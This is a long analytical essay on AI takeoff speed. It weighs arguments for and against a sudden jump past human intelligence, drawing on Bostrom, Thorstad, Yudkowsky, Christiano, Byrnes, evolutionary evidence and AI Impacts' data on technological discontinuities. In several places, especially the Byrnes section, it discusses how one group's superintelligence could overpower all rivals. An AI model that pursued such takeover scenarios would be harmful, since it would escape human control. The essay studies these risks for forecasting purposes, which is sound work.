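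Comparisons of computing power with performance depend on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one. If a rating rises linearly, the odds of winning therefore grow exponentially. A rating that rises linearly can also pass human level. One of Caplan's commenters noted that by 2013, cheap chess software on an ordinary computer had a rating above 3,000, while the greatest human players had peaked at around 2,800.

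### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers based his argument on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine that is 10% more intelligent could then design one that is better by another 10%, and so on. He supported the thesis only briefly, observing that Alan Turing's design ability was greater than an average person's by a fairly small amount, but this was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

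Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns won't diminish over many rounds of improvement. He also objects to equating intelligence with the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, and they didn't design computers.

Both replies seem right that one anecdote can't support a general law. Even if the thesis were true, it wouldn't by itself imply a sudden jump. At 10% per round, a thousandfold increase takes about 73 rounds. If each round took a year because the machines had to build new chips and run new experiments, the crossing would take about 73 years.

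Bostrom's hyperbolic model requires the stronger assumption that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He supported this with the history of computing, in which capacity had doubled about every 18 months while effort, he supposed, stayed roughly constant. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, as the eighteen-fold fall in productivity shows, and that a computer with twice the transistors is not twice as intelligent. He finds Bostrom's other suggestions either modest or unsupported. Bostrom suggests that an AI might improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, but Thorstad replies that humanity already has that knowledge and we have made only limited progress with it. No single person has read it all, however, so the AI might still gain more from it than we have. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, but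 he gives no evidence that such an insight exists.

Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch challenged Thorstad's argument in the comments on *Summary* (Harris, 2024), a short account of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sevilla said that standard economic models can produce hyperbolic growth even when ideas get much harder to find, if AI can do most useful work and the proceeds pay for more AI workers. Thorstad replied that diminishing returns were only one of his reasons and were never meant to be decisive, and that his paper was about intelligence, not the economy. Another commenter, RobertM, asked what evidence Thorstad would accept short of an actual intelligence explosion. In the paper, Thorstad asks for strong reasons to expect the growth but doesn't say what they would look like.

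Thorstad's arguments are about speed, so they don't rule out a slow crossing. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He also says that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. Someone could accept everything in his paper and still expect AI to pass the best scientists in fifteen years and be far ahead of them a century later. In terms of the probabilities set out at the start, his arguments are a much stronger reason to lower the chance that a crossing would be sudden than to lower the chance that one happens. Steady progress in today's systems doesn't refute him, because his arguments allow for it.

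### One method and every method

Many people who say that AI can't reach human level mean that a particular kind of AI can't. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known example. Alliancy quoted him in September 2026 as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. But LeCun thinks another kind of machine could get there, and his 2022 paper on the subject is titled *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*.

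Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such claims by the obstacle they propose. A task may be impossible for any computer, or too slow to compute in practice. A model may be unable to represent the solution, or unable to learn it from a realistic amount of data. Some critics think that human thought isn't computation.

LeCun argues that human-level language requires a world model, roughly an internal picture of how the world works, and that language models don't have one. Guerzhoy classifies this as a claim about learning. A large enough neural network can represent almost any mechanism, probably including a world model, so the doubt is whether a network can learn one from text.

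Researchers can sometimes prove that a method can't work. An n-gram model, an old kind of language model, predicts each word from a fixed number of words before it. It can't add two numbers of arbitrary length, however much text it trains on, because the digits it needs may be too far back. Nobody has a similar proof for modern language models, although critics often compare them to n-grams.

The recent results in forecasting and mathematics challenge LeCun's view because they come from systems that grew out of language models. LeCun could reply that neither field requires a machine to cope with the physical world. He could also say that developers no longer rely on text alone, since they now train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. That would be reasonable, but as developers add more to these systems, what a pure language model could have done matters less for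 the future of AI.

Even if LeCun is right, a sudden jump is still possible. If AI lacks one essential ingredient, it might stall below human level for twenty years and then pass it quickly when someone finds that ingredient.

Anyone who claims that no method can cross the gap has to explain how human minds arose. Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process could produce them in a feasible amount of time, then either a central assumption of computer science is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. This is a good argument against the claim that the gap can never be crossed, but it gives weaker support for crossing it in the next fifty years, since evolution had a whole planet and billions of years.

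This argument doesn't apply to the physicist Roger Penrose's view, because he thinks the brain does something no ordinary computer can do. He bases this on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Better AI can't directly refute his claim about the brain. But if AI keeps proving theorems that mathematicians couldn't, it will matter less whether mathematicians have an ability that computers lack.

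### The proof that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from data. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program for it exists, but they deny that anyone could find that program in a realistic amount of time. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

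They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each item of data pairs a situation s with something that a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no larger than some fixed size, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n measures how long a description of the situation needs to be. If people might show any of 5 behaviours out of 1,000, a random guess is human-like 0.5% of the time. The program only has to beat guessing by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast, and Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time.

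The proof links this task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. In that problem, you are given samples of inputs and outputs and must decide whether a small, fast program predicts the output perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If it beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it kept failing, there is probably none. You would have a fast solution to a problem that has no fast solution, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist. (This relies on the unproven but widely held belief that no fast algorithm, even a randomised one, can solve the hardest problems of this type.)

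*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern, so the proof only rules out a method that could learn almost any pattern. Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that can learn human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, people who play chess follow the rules, and the scenes people look at have regularities.

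To show that the proof was flawed, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour in it with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that this task is intractable too, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown only that some patterns are easy to compute but impossible to learn in a reasonable time, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

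One could try to repair the proof by finding some human behaviour that can't be learned, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. No amount of data will teach a machine to predict the result, but another person couldn't predict it either, so it would be strange to require this of human-level AI. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is too hard to learn, but it might be, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved otherwise.

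The theorem describes how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so the performance of current systems can't refute it. That performance does contradict what van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem about practice. They write that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard of slightly beating chance. For text, chance means stringing characters together at random. A system that holds a conversation does far better than that, even if careful tests find many ways in which it differs from a person.

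The theorem is also about imitating people, which superintelligence doesn't require. An AI can learn mathematics by attempting proofs and having software check them. If the proofs are correct, it doesn't matter whether a human would have written them.

### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that AI cannot reach human-level intelligence or surpass it. Rapaport (2023) sets out their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* They claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do. But the brain is a complex system, they argue, and no such model of a complex system is possible.

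They define a complex system as one whose behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and in which averages over time and space lose essential information. They argue that data from such a system will never fit a predictive model. They apply this to language as well, and say there is no stable source of examples from which a machine could learn it.

Rapaport, a computer scientist, objects that Landgrebe and Smith have at most ruled out the mathematics we have now. They write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", but to prove impossibility they would have to rule out unknown types too. Rapaport also notes that the complex-systems experts they cite call such systems algorithmic and reject the idea that nobody can understand them.

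His other, more fundamental objection is that AI researchers mostly want a machine that does what intelligent people do, even if it doesn't work exactly as a brain does. The machine doesn't have to be perfect either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. If human-level AI doesn't require an exact emulation of the brain, the brain's unpredictability doesn't show that such AI is impossible.

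AI's progress in language has made Landgrebe and Smith's position harder to defend. They describe mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and they thought machines could not achieve it because nobody can predict how a conversation will go. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI they tested was more persuasive than champion debaters. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that persuading someone by text falls well short of mastering language, but they would then need to say what a machine would have to do in conversation to prove them wrong.

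## Thresholds and the step from apes to humans

A sudden jump doesn't require an AI that redesigns itself. It could also come from a threshold effect, in which a small change in an underlying quantity produces a large change in the outcome. The standard example is a nuclear chain reaction. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. After n generations, a starting number N has become

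N × kⁿ

Suppose we start with a million neutrons and wait 1,000 generations. If k is 0.99, only about 43 neutrons remain, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.000043. If k is 1.01, there are about 21 billion, because 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 20,959. A 2% difference in k changes the result by a factor of nearly 500 million.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses nuclear chain reactions to argue that smooth progress in AI doesn't guarantee a smooth outcome. Adding a little more uranium can push k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, past 1. The reaction then grows exponentially, even though nothing unusual happens to any single neutron. AI's test scores could likewise keep rising steadily while its power over the world leaps.

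Growth past a threshold can be fast or slow. Whether the neutrons multiply depends on k, but how fast they multiply also depends on how long each generation lasts. If a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, the 1,000 generations take one second. If each generation were a month of AI research, they would take 83 years.

Neutrons make more neutrons, so a chain reaction is also a feedback loop, like AI that does AI research. The main argument for a jump without such a loop comes from human evolution.

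### The ape-human argument

Yudkowsky leaned heavily on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans when he debated Christiano in late 2021. The argument has three premises:

1. Human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains.
2. The differences between them evolved in a short time, by evolution's standards.
3. Humans are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees.

If all three are true, a small change in a brain can produce a large gain in power, and a small change in an AI system might do the same.

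The first premise is true of gross anatomy. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra module for engineering. The most obvious difference is that our brains are three or four times larger. But nobody knows which differences in wiring mattered, so nobody can tell whether the equivalent change would be small for an AI developer.

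Brain size alone doesn't explain much. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys but did not come to dominate the planet. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of only about 430 cubic centimetres, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024). That is about the size of an ape's brain.

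AI systems have also grown far more than fourfold. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is about five quadruplings in four years, and none of them put AI as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. Parameters aren't neurons, so the comparison is loose, but it gives us no reason to expect the next quadrupling to create such a gap.

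For the second premise, Alexander tries converting evolutionary time into AI time. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago, which is the last 1.4% of evolutionary history if that history began 500 million years ago. The same share of the seventy years of AI research is about one year. An AI that went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year would count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure, since a chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output first.

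Alexander himself calls this comparison forced, because nothing ties the speed of AI research to the speed of evolution. It is also hard to say when the year would start. AI systems could play chess and write essays before they could reliably do many things chimpanzees do easily, such as climbing a tree, so they were never at chimpanzee level in every ability.

### Brains in the fossil record

The seven million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees is a short time for evolution, but long enough to leave fossils showing many intermediate brain sizes. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, gathered 285 measurements of skull capacity and 431 estimates of body mass from hominins, the group that includes humans and our extinct relatives since that split. Because dates, species labels and family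 trees are uncertain for fossils this old, the team made 1,000 versions of the data, paired each with a different plausible family tree, and ran every model on all of them.

They tested whether brains grew relative to bodies within each species or mainly when a new species split off. They found that brains grew within species, and faster in more recent ones, while the number of splits in a species' ancestry did not predict its brain size. This counts against the older view that brains grew in short bursts separated by long periods without change. One weakness is that 184 of the 285 skulls had no matching body mass, so the team drew one at random from other fossils of the same species. A different way of filling the gaps gave the same results.

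Researchers disagree about whether hominin brains grew smoothly. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) describes a fourfold increase, from about 350 millilitres in the earliest hominins to a peak average of 1,499 in *Homo sapiens*, but finds long stretches in which brains hardly changed. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, found that the growth accelerated.

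On either account, brains passed through the sizes in between. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because someone who believes in a threshold expects the underlying quantity to rise gradually, as k does. The argument depends on a jump in what hominins could do, and their tools are the best evidence of that.

### Ability in the archaeological record

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured how complicated stone tools were to make. They counted the steps in each method of manufacture, which Paige compared in Scientific American to the steps in a recipe. They then needed to know how many steps are possible without cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that builds up over generations until no one could invent it all alone. For this they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, the work of modern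 people with no experience of shaping stone, and random chipping. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

| Period | Steps per tool | Compared with tools possible without cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million years ago | 1–6 | Within the range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Overlapping it, sometimes slightly above |
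| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Often far above |

The maximum rose by one step in the first 2.7 million years and by eleven in the last 600,000, while brains grew gradually throughout. This looks a lot like a threshold effect, and it is the best evidence for one in the hominin record.

It still describes a change over hundreds of thousands of years. The count of steps may also have missed earlier progress, since people can build on old knowledge to make something simpler and better. *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) similarly objects that classic studies of accumulating inventions show that new inventions grew out of old ones, but not that they became more complex.

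*Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) compared how deeply chimpanzees and human toolmakers nest one action inside another. Chimpanzees scored −0.46, makers of Oldowan tools (the oldest common type of stone tool) scored −0.04, and makers of the later Acheulean tools, which include hand-axes, scored 1.19. By this measure, the bigger step came between two kinds of human toolmaking, well after our ancestors had separated from chimpanzees. But Oldowan sequences had the most rules per sequence, so the ranking depends on the measure.

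*A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools. If so, they kept this knowledge for a very long time before adding much to it. Key's review, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026), lists several inventions from before 600,000 years ago, including systematically made bone tools by 1.5 million years ago and the use of fire by at least 780,000 years ago. It also notes that new features appeared some time after 1.7 million years ago in a region of the frontal lobe that includes an area important for speech. Paige and Perreault's date for cumulative culture is surprisingly late by comparison.

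One explanation is that several abilities had to become good enough before any of them became useful. If Anyone Builds It suggests that the same could be true of AI, and that better long-term memory, for instance, might be the last ability needed. It also says that nobody knows what the thresholds were for humans or how close AI is to one. The ape-human argument is therefore a reason not to rule out a jump, but we can't use it to predict when one will happen or how likely it is.

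### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano concedes that the chimpanzee example is awkward for him. He answers, in a passage Alexander quotes, that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology or science. They needed to survive and have offspring, and being slightly better at designing things would have helped very little. Simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could therefore fail to happen for millions of years. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness. If a simple change would make their product ten times better, they will make it as soon as they can, so there should be no large store of easy gains left to discover.

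Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such a jump could happen only at a company whose boss had ignored profit for years.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* infers from this view that selecting for the things humans are good at should be able to produce a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that is like us but somewhat worse. *Homo floresiensis* may be an example, though we know too little about its mind to be sure.

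Yudkowsky answers that human brains are general enough to do things they never evolved to do. Building a nuclear power plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and natural selection never trained any animal in all of these. It selected our ancestors for chipping hand-axes, making water pouches and outwitting each other, and the brains that could do this could also do nuclear engineering. He accepts that the path will look somewhat different when developers aim for generality directly. But he doubts that they must first build an AI with almost all of the depth in most subjects and only a tenth of the practical effect.

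The fossil evidence partly supports both of them. Key's review describes how tool use and bodies shaped each other. People with longer fingers and stronger grips use stone flakes more efficiently, so tool use would have selected for better hands, which would have made tools more useful. Selection for technology was therefore probably under way long before 600,000 years ago, and brains improved by small steps during that time, as Christiano would predict. But for over two million years before the rapid rise, tools stayed close to what untrained people can make, which is little progress for such a long period of selection.

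Christiano's argument is strong for improvements that developers already know how to make. A competitive company won't ignore a cheap improvement, but it can't use one that nobody has discovered. His argument therefore also requires each ingredient of general intelligence to be useful on its own, so that developers can find and sell them separately. Progress since 2021 fits this fairly well. The AI forecasting bots described earlier went from far behind professional forecasters to roughly level with them in less than a year, and weaker systems were useful along the way.

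Alexander concluded that we shouldn't put much weight on the chimpanzee comparison, and that Yudkowsky's case depends on AI improving AI. He seems right about the comparison, although it does show that general intelligence can emerge as a by-product of selection for something narrower. Developers could be similarly surprised if, for example, they trained a system for programming and it became much better at everything else.

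### Whether culture made the difference

Some anthropologists, most famously Joseph Henrich, agree with Chollet that human success comes mostly from accumulated knowledge. On this view, a person who had learned nothing from others would be far less impressive than the third premise suggests. AI Impacts thinks it is unclear whether humans succeed through better individual intelligence or through better group intelligence, made possible by innovations such as language.

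The timing supports this up to a point. Farming, writing and spaceflight all came within the last 12,000 years or so, without any further growth in brain size. But chimpanzees raised among people don't learn engineering, so an individual brain's ability to learn from the culture around it matters too.

Culture can also have a threshold of its own. Suppose each generation of a group remembers a share f of what the last one knew and adds one new idea. Its stock of ideas levels off at

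1 / (1 − f)

If people remember 90% of what their parents knew, the group ends up with 10 ideas, but if they remember 99%, it ends up with 100. A modest improvement in teaching or memory therefore gives the group ten times as much knowledge without making any individual ten times as clever. The group would still need about 70 generations to get halfway to the new level, or about 1,700 years if a generation lasts 25. Under the cultural reply, then, a small change can have a large effect, but in humans that effect builds slowly.

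Unlike our ancestors, AI begins with human culture, so it doesn't need to invent language or science. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that language and science may therefore not be thresholds for AI, as they perhaps were for us. One could also conclude the opposite, that AI already has everything that took us so long to develop and lacks only some individual ability, which it might gain quickly.

If humans became powerful by sharing knowledge among many minds, it is natural to expect AI to do the same, through many firms that copy each other's ideas. This gives some support to a decentralised crossing. But the minds that shared knowledge were all human, and only one species made the crossing. Chimpanzees did not share in the benefits, and Neanderthals went extinct despite having large brains and tools of their own.

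A single company could also run a million AI systems that shared everything they learned with each other but not with outsiders. These systems would have a culture, but it would belong to one project. The cultural reply therefore supports a decentralised crossing only if knowledge moves between AI projects about as easily as within them.

### Byrnes's case for a new method

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, thinks one missing idea could let AI cross the gap suddenly and locally. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as one general learning method. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and the instructions for building it fit in our small genome. With this one design, humans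 invented farming, computers and rockets, which had nothing to do with surviving on the savannah.

Like LeCun, Byrnes expects language models to stall and a different method to succeed. He makes several estimates about that method:

- A single gaming graphics card could train it to human level, with a thousandth of the computing power used for language models in 2022.
- Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. (Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years.) He says the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same distance.
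- The crossing would take between zero and two years, and a single training run might cover all of it.
- The method will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he stresses that nobody knows.

Byrnes argues that so little work would remain because the new method would learn differently from language models. Language models mostly imitate text that people wrote, which makes them useful quickly but makes it harder for them to go beyond human knowledge. The new method would resemble AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It would have to learn from scratch, and any obstacle that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would already have stopped it from using language or doing useful research. Once it could do those things, developers could make it larger and faster, or run many copies.

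Byrnes's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that AI improves at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. People who expect an explosion usually imagine that AIs doing AI research will increase the effort. Byrnes instead expects the difficulty to fall.

Christiano would ask why nobody has already found such a valuable method. Byrnes replies that good ideas that are simple in hindsight can still take a long time to find. Wheels on suitcases came late, and nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize. This shows that an undiscovered method is possible, but the figure of 30 person-years is a separate claim, and commenters on his post objected strongly to it.

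### Objections to Byrnes

One commenter argued that a weaker and less efficient version of the new method would come first. Somebody with a large data centre would use it to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, which would smooth the transition. The commenter added that a simple idea can still need a lot of development, since the core of a modern language model can be explained in about thirty pages but took years of research to turn into today's systems.

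The commenter estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power improved AlphaZero's play at Go by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. Going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman 7.5 would then take about 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI in general, the commenter expected a gain closer to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much (10^(5.5 / 1.2)).

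If one gaming card were enough for human-level AI, a large company could use a data centre to supply much of that increase almost at once, which would fit Byrnes's view. But the same data centre could have brought a cruder version of the method to human level earlier. The more easily developers can buy extra computing power, the less reason there is to expect the method to stay unimpressive until it is nearly finished.

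Another objection is that the brain probably contains many innovations that were each useful when they appeared, because evolution keeps changes that help. If there are twenty, AI developers might find a few, build an expensive or mediocre general AI, and need years to find the rest. A reply in the comments gave the example of the steam engine, which engineers also developed through a series of cruder working machines. Someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may still have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Either outcome is possible, depending on whether developers rediscover the brain's innovations in a useful order.

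Byrnes answered that he measures from the point where the new method does something impressive that language models can't. Early versions may well exist before then, he said, but few people will notice or use them. He also doubted that imitation would help, because a person who automatically repeated what others said would learn less. The first commenter replied that people learn a great deal from others, and that developers need only find some way to use the data. In a note from July 2026, Byrnes added that language models have had a long series of efficiency gains because they depend on data and computing power, so the same gains wouldn't apply to brain-like AI.

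His answer makes the 0 to 30 figure easier to defend, but it also shrinks the jump as language models improve. In 2025 he predicted that language models would remain productivity tools, in the same class as programming software. Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 counts against this, despite doubts about how the company measured it. If language models come close to the best human experts before they stall, a new method will have to be better than that to impress anyone, and its sudden rise would start near the top of the human range.

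The crossing might not stay confined to one group for long either. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once they knew the method, and that a training run would take a couple of weeks. If the method leaked early, the first group's lead could shrink to little more than the length of a training run. He still expects its system to be able to overpower every rival, which requires either the group to keep the method secret or a lead of a few weeks to be enough.

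## How past technologies and AI systems have passed human performance

Christiano's main reason for expecting continuous progress applies to almost any technology. A slightly worse version of a useful technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself. If many people want the technology and the worse version is nearly as valuable, someone will probably build the worse version first. The better version then replaces something almost as good, so the world changes only a little when it arrives.

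AI Impacts makes a similar argument against the idea that AI will advance in a sudden jump because software is easy to copy. A company with a better audio player can put it on millions of computers within days, but those computers already have an audio player that is only slightly worse.

The argument applies only when a worse version is still useful. A bridge that is nine-tenths built is useless, so it doesn't open until it is finished. The argument is also only about what usually happens. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

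### A search for jumps in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated in 2020, looked for exceptions. The team collected 21 cases that seemed likely to involve a jump, such as the cotton gin and penicillin, and studied 38 trends connected with them. They measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came:

(new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

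Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a jump of 95 years. The team called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it. Ten events produced jumps that were both:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
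|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
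| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest span | Over 100 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained a large, robust jump, but the team had chosen trends that looked likely to contain one. In a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one of the investigators explained that the 32% is a share of candidates that had passed some screening, and that it gives no evidence of how common jumps are overall. At most, it is a loose upper bound.

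*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found more jumps in trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other trends. The 16 single-feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in whatever people are mainly trying to improve. Some of the record-breakers were not very useful. The ship *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

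Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect unusually fast progress afterwards.

### Nuclear weapons, aeroplanes and AlphaGo

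Yudkowsky argues that the most important inventions had no slightly worse predecessor. His examples include nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Nuclear weapons are a strong example of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump: nuclear fission was a newly discovered source of energy, it needs a critical mass to work, and the United States suddenly spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) on developing a bomb. Also, by the time physicists realised a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. AI companies, by contrast, have been raising their spending for years, so a sudden burst of money is less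 likely to cause a jump in AI.

The bomb also looks less sudden when measured by explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts found no clear improvement on that measure, though it considers this evidence weak. In the 2021 debate, Christiano called the bomb roughly the outer limit of what he found plausible for AI.

The Wright brothers are a weaker example of a sudden jump. Yudkowsky is right that theirs was the first aeroplane that could fly, and AI Impacts' method does not count first steps from zero. But the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, at a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. Ocean liners averaged that speed by 1909, so even if an aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. Air speed records from 1903 to 1976 contain one jump of more than ten years' progress, a 19-year jump in 1956.

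The large jump in transatlantic speed came in 1919, when an aeroplane first crossed the Atlantic without stopping, about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed. Gradual improvements in speed and range thus produced a sudden jump in the record. AI could overtake people in the same way. It might improve at most parts of a scientist's job for years while being too unreliable to work alone, and be far better than people at those parts by the time it became reliable enough.

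AI Impacts' study covered only two trends in AI, and neither had a jump as large as ten years of progress at its earlier rate. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an annual image-recognition contest, up to the success of a neural network called AlexNet in 2012.

Progress in Go may have been more sudden. According to *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion in six months. In the 2021 debate, Christiano estimated that this was about ten years ahead of trend. He noted that a later version of the winning program was rated about 3,200 points above a 2012 system, when the earlier trend had been about 200 points a year. That is 16 years of progress in about 5. He reduced the resulting 11-year lead slightly because the program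 used more computing power and because ratings based on a program's games against itself tend to be too high.

AlphaGo's advance was on the border of a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definitions. Yudkowsky worried that someone had picked the measure in hindsight to make the result look predictable, but Christiano replied that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014. He attributed the fast progress to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that AI can improve suddenly in a neglected area, but weaker evidence about the areas where companies compete hardest.

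### How long AI took to pass people

If the village idiot and Einstein are as close together as Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence suggests, AI should pass from one to the other quickly. In most games it didn't:

| Task | Period | Years from beginner to top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957–2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956–1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987–2017 | Over 30 |
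| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | From 1998 | About 21 |
| Labelling photographs | 2012–2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the time from a program with a beginner's rating of about 800 to the first program rated higher than any human. It uses this endpoint, nine years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a program is better overall. The draughts figures come from Grace (2020), and the Go figures come from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) measures only up to the level of a strong professional, so passing every human would have taken at least as long.

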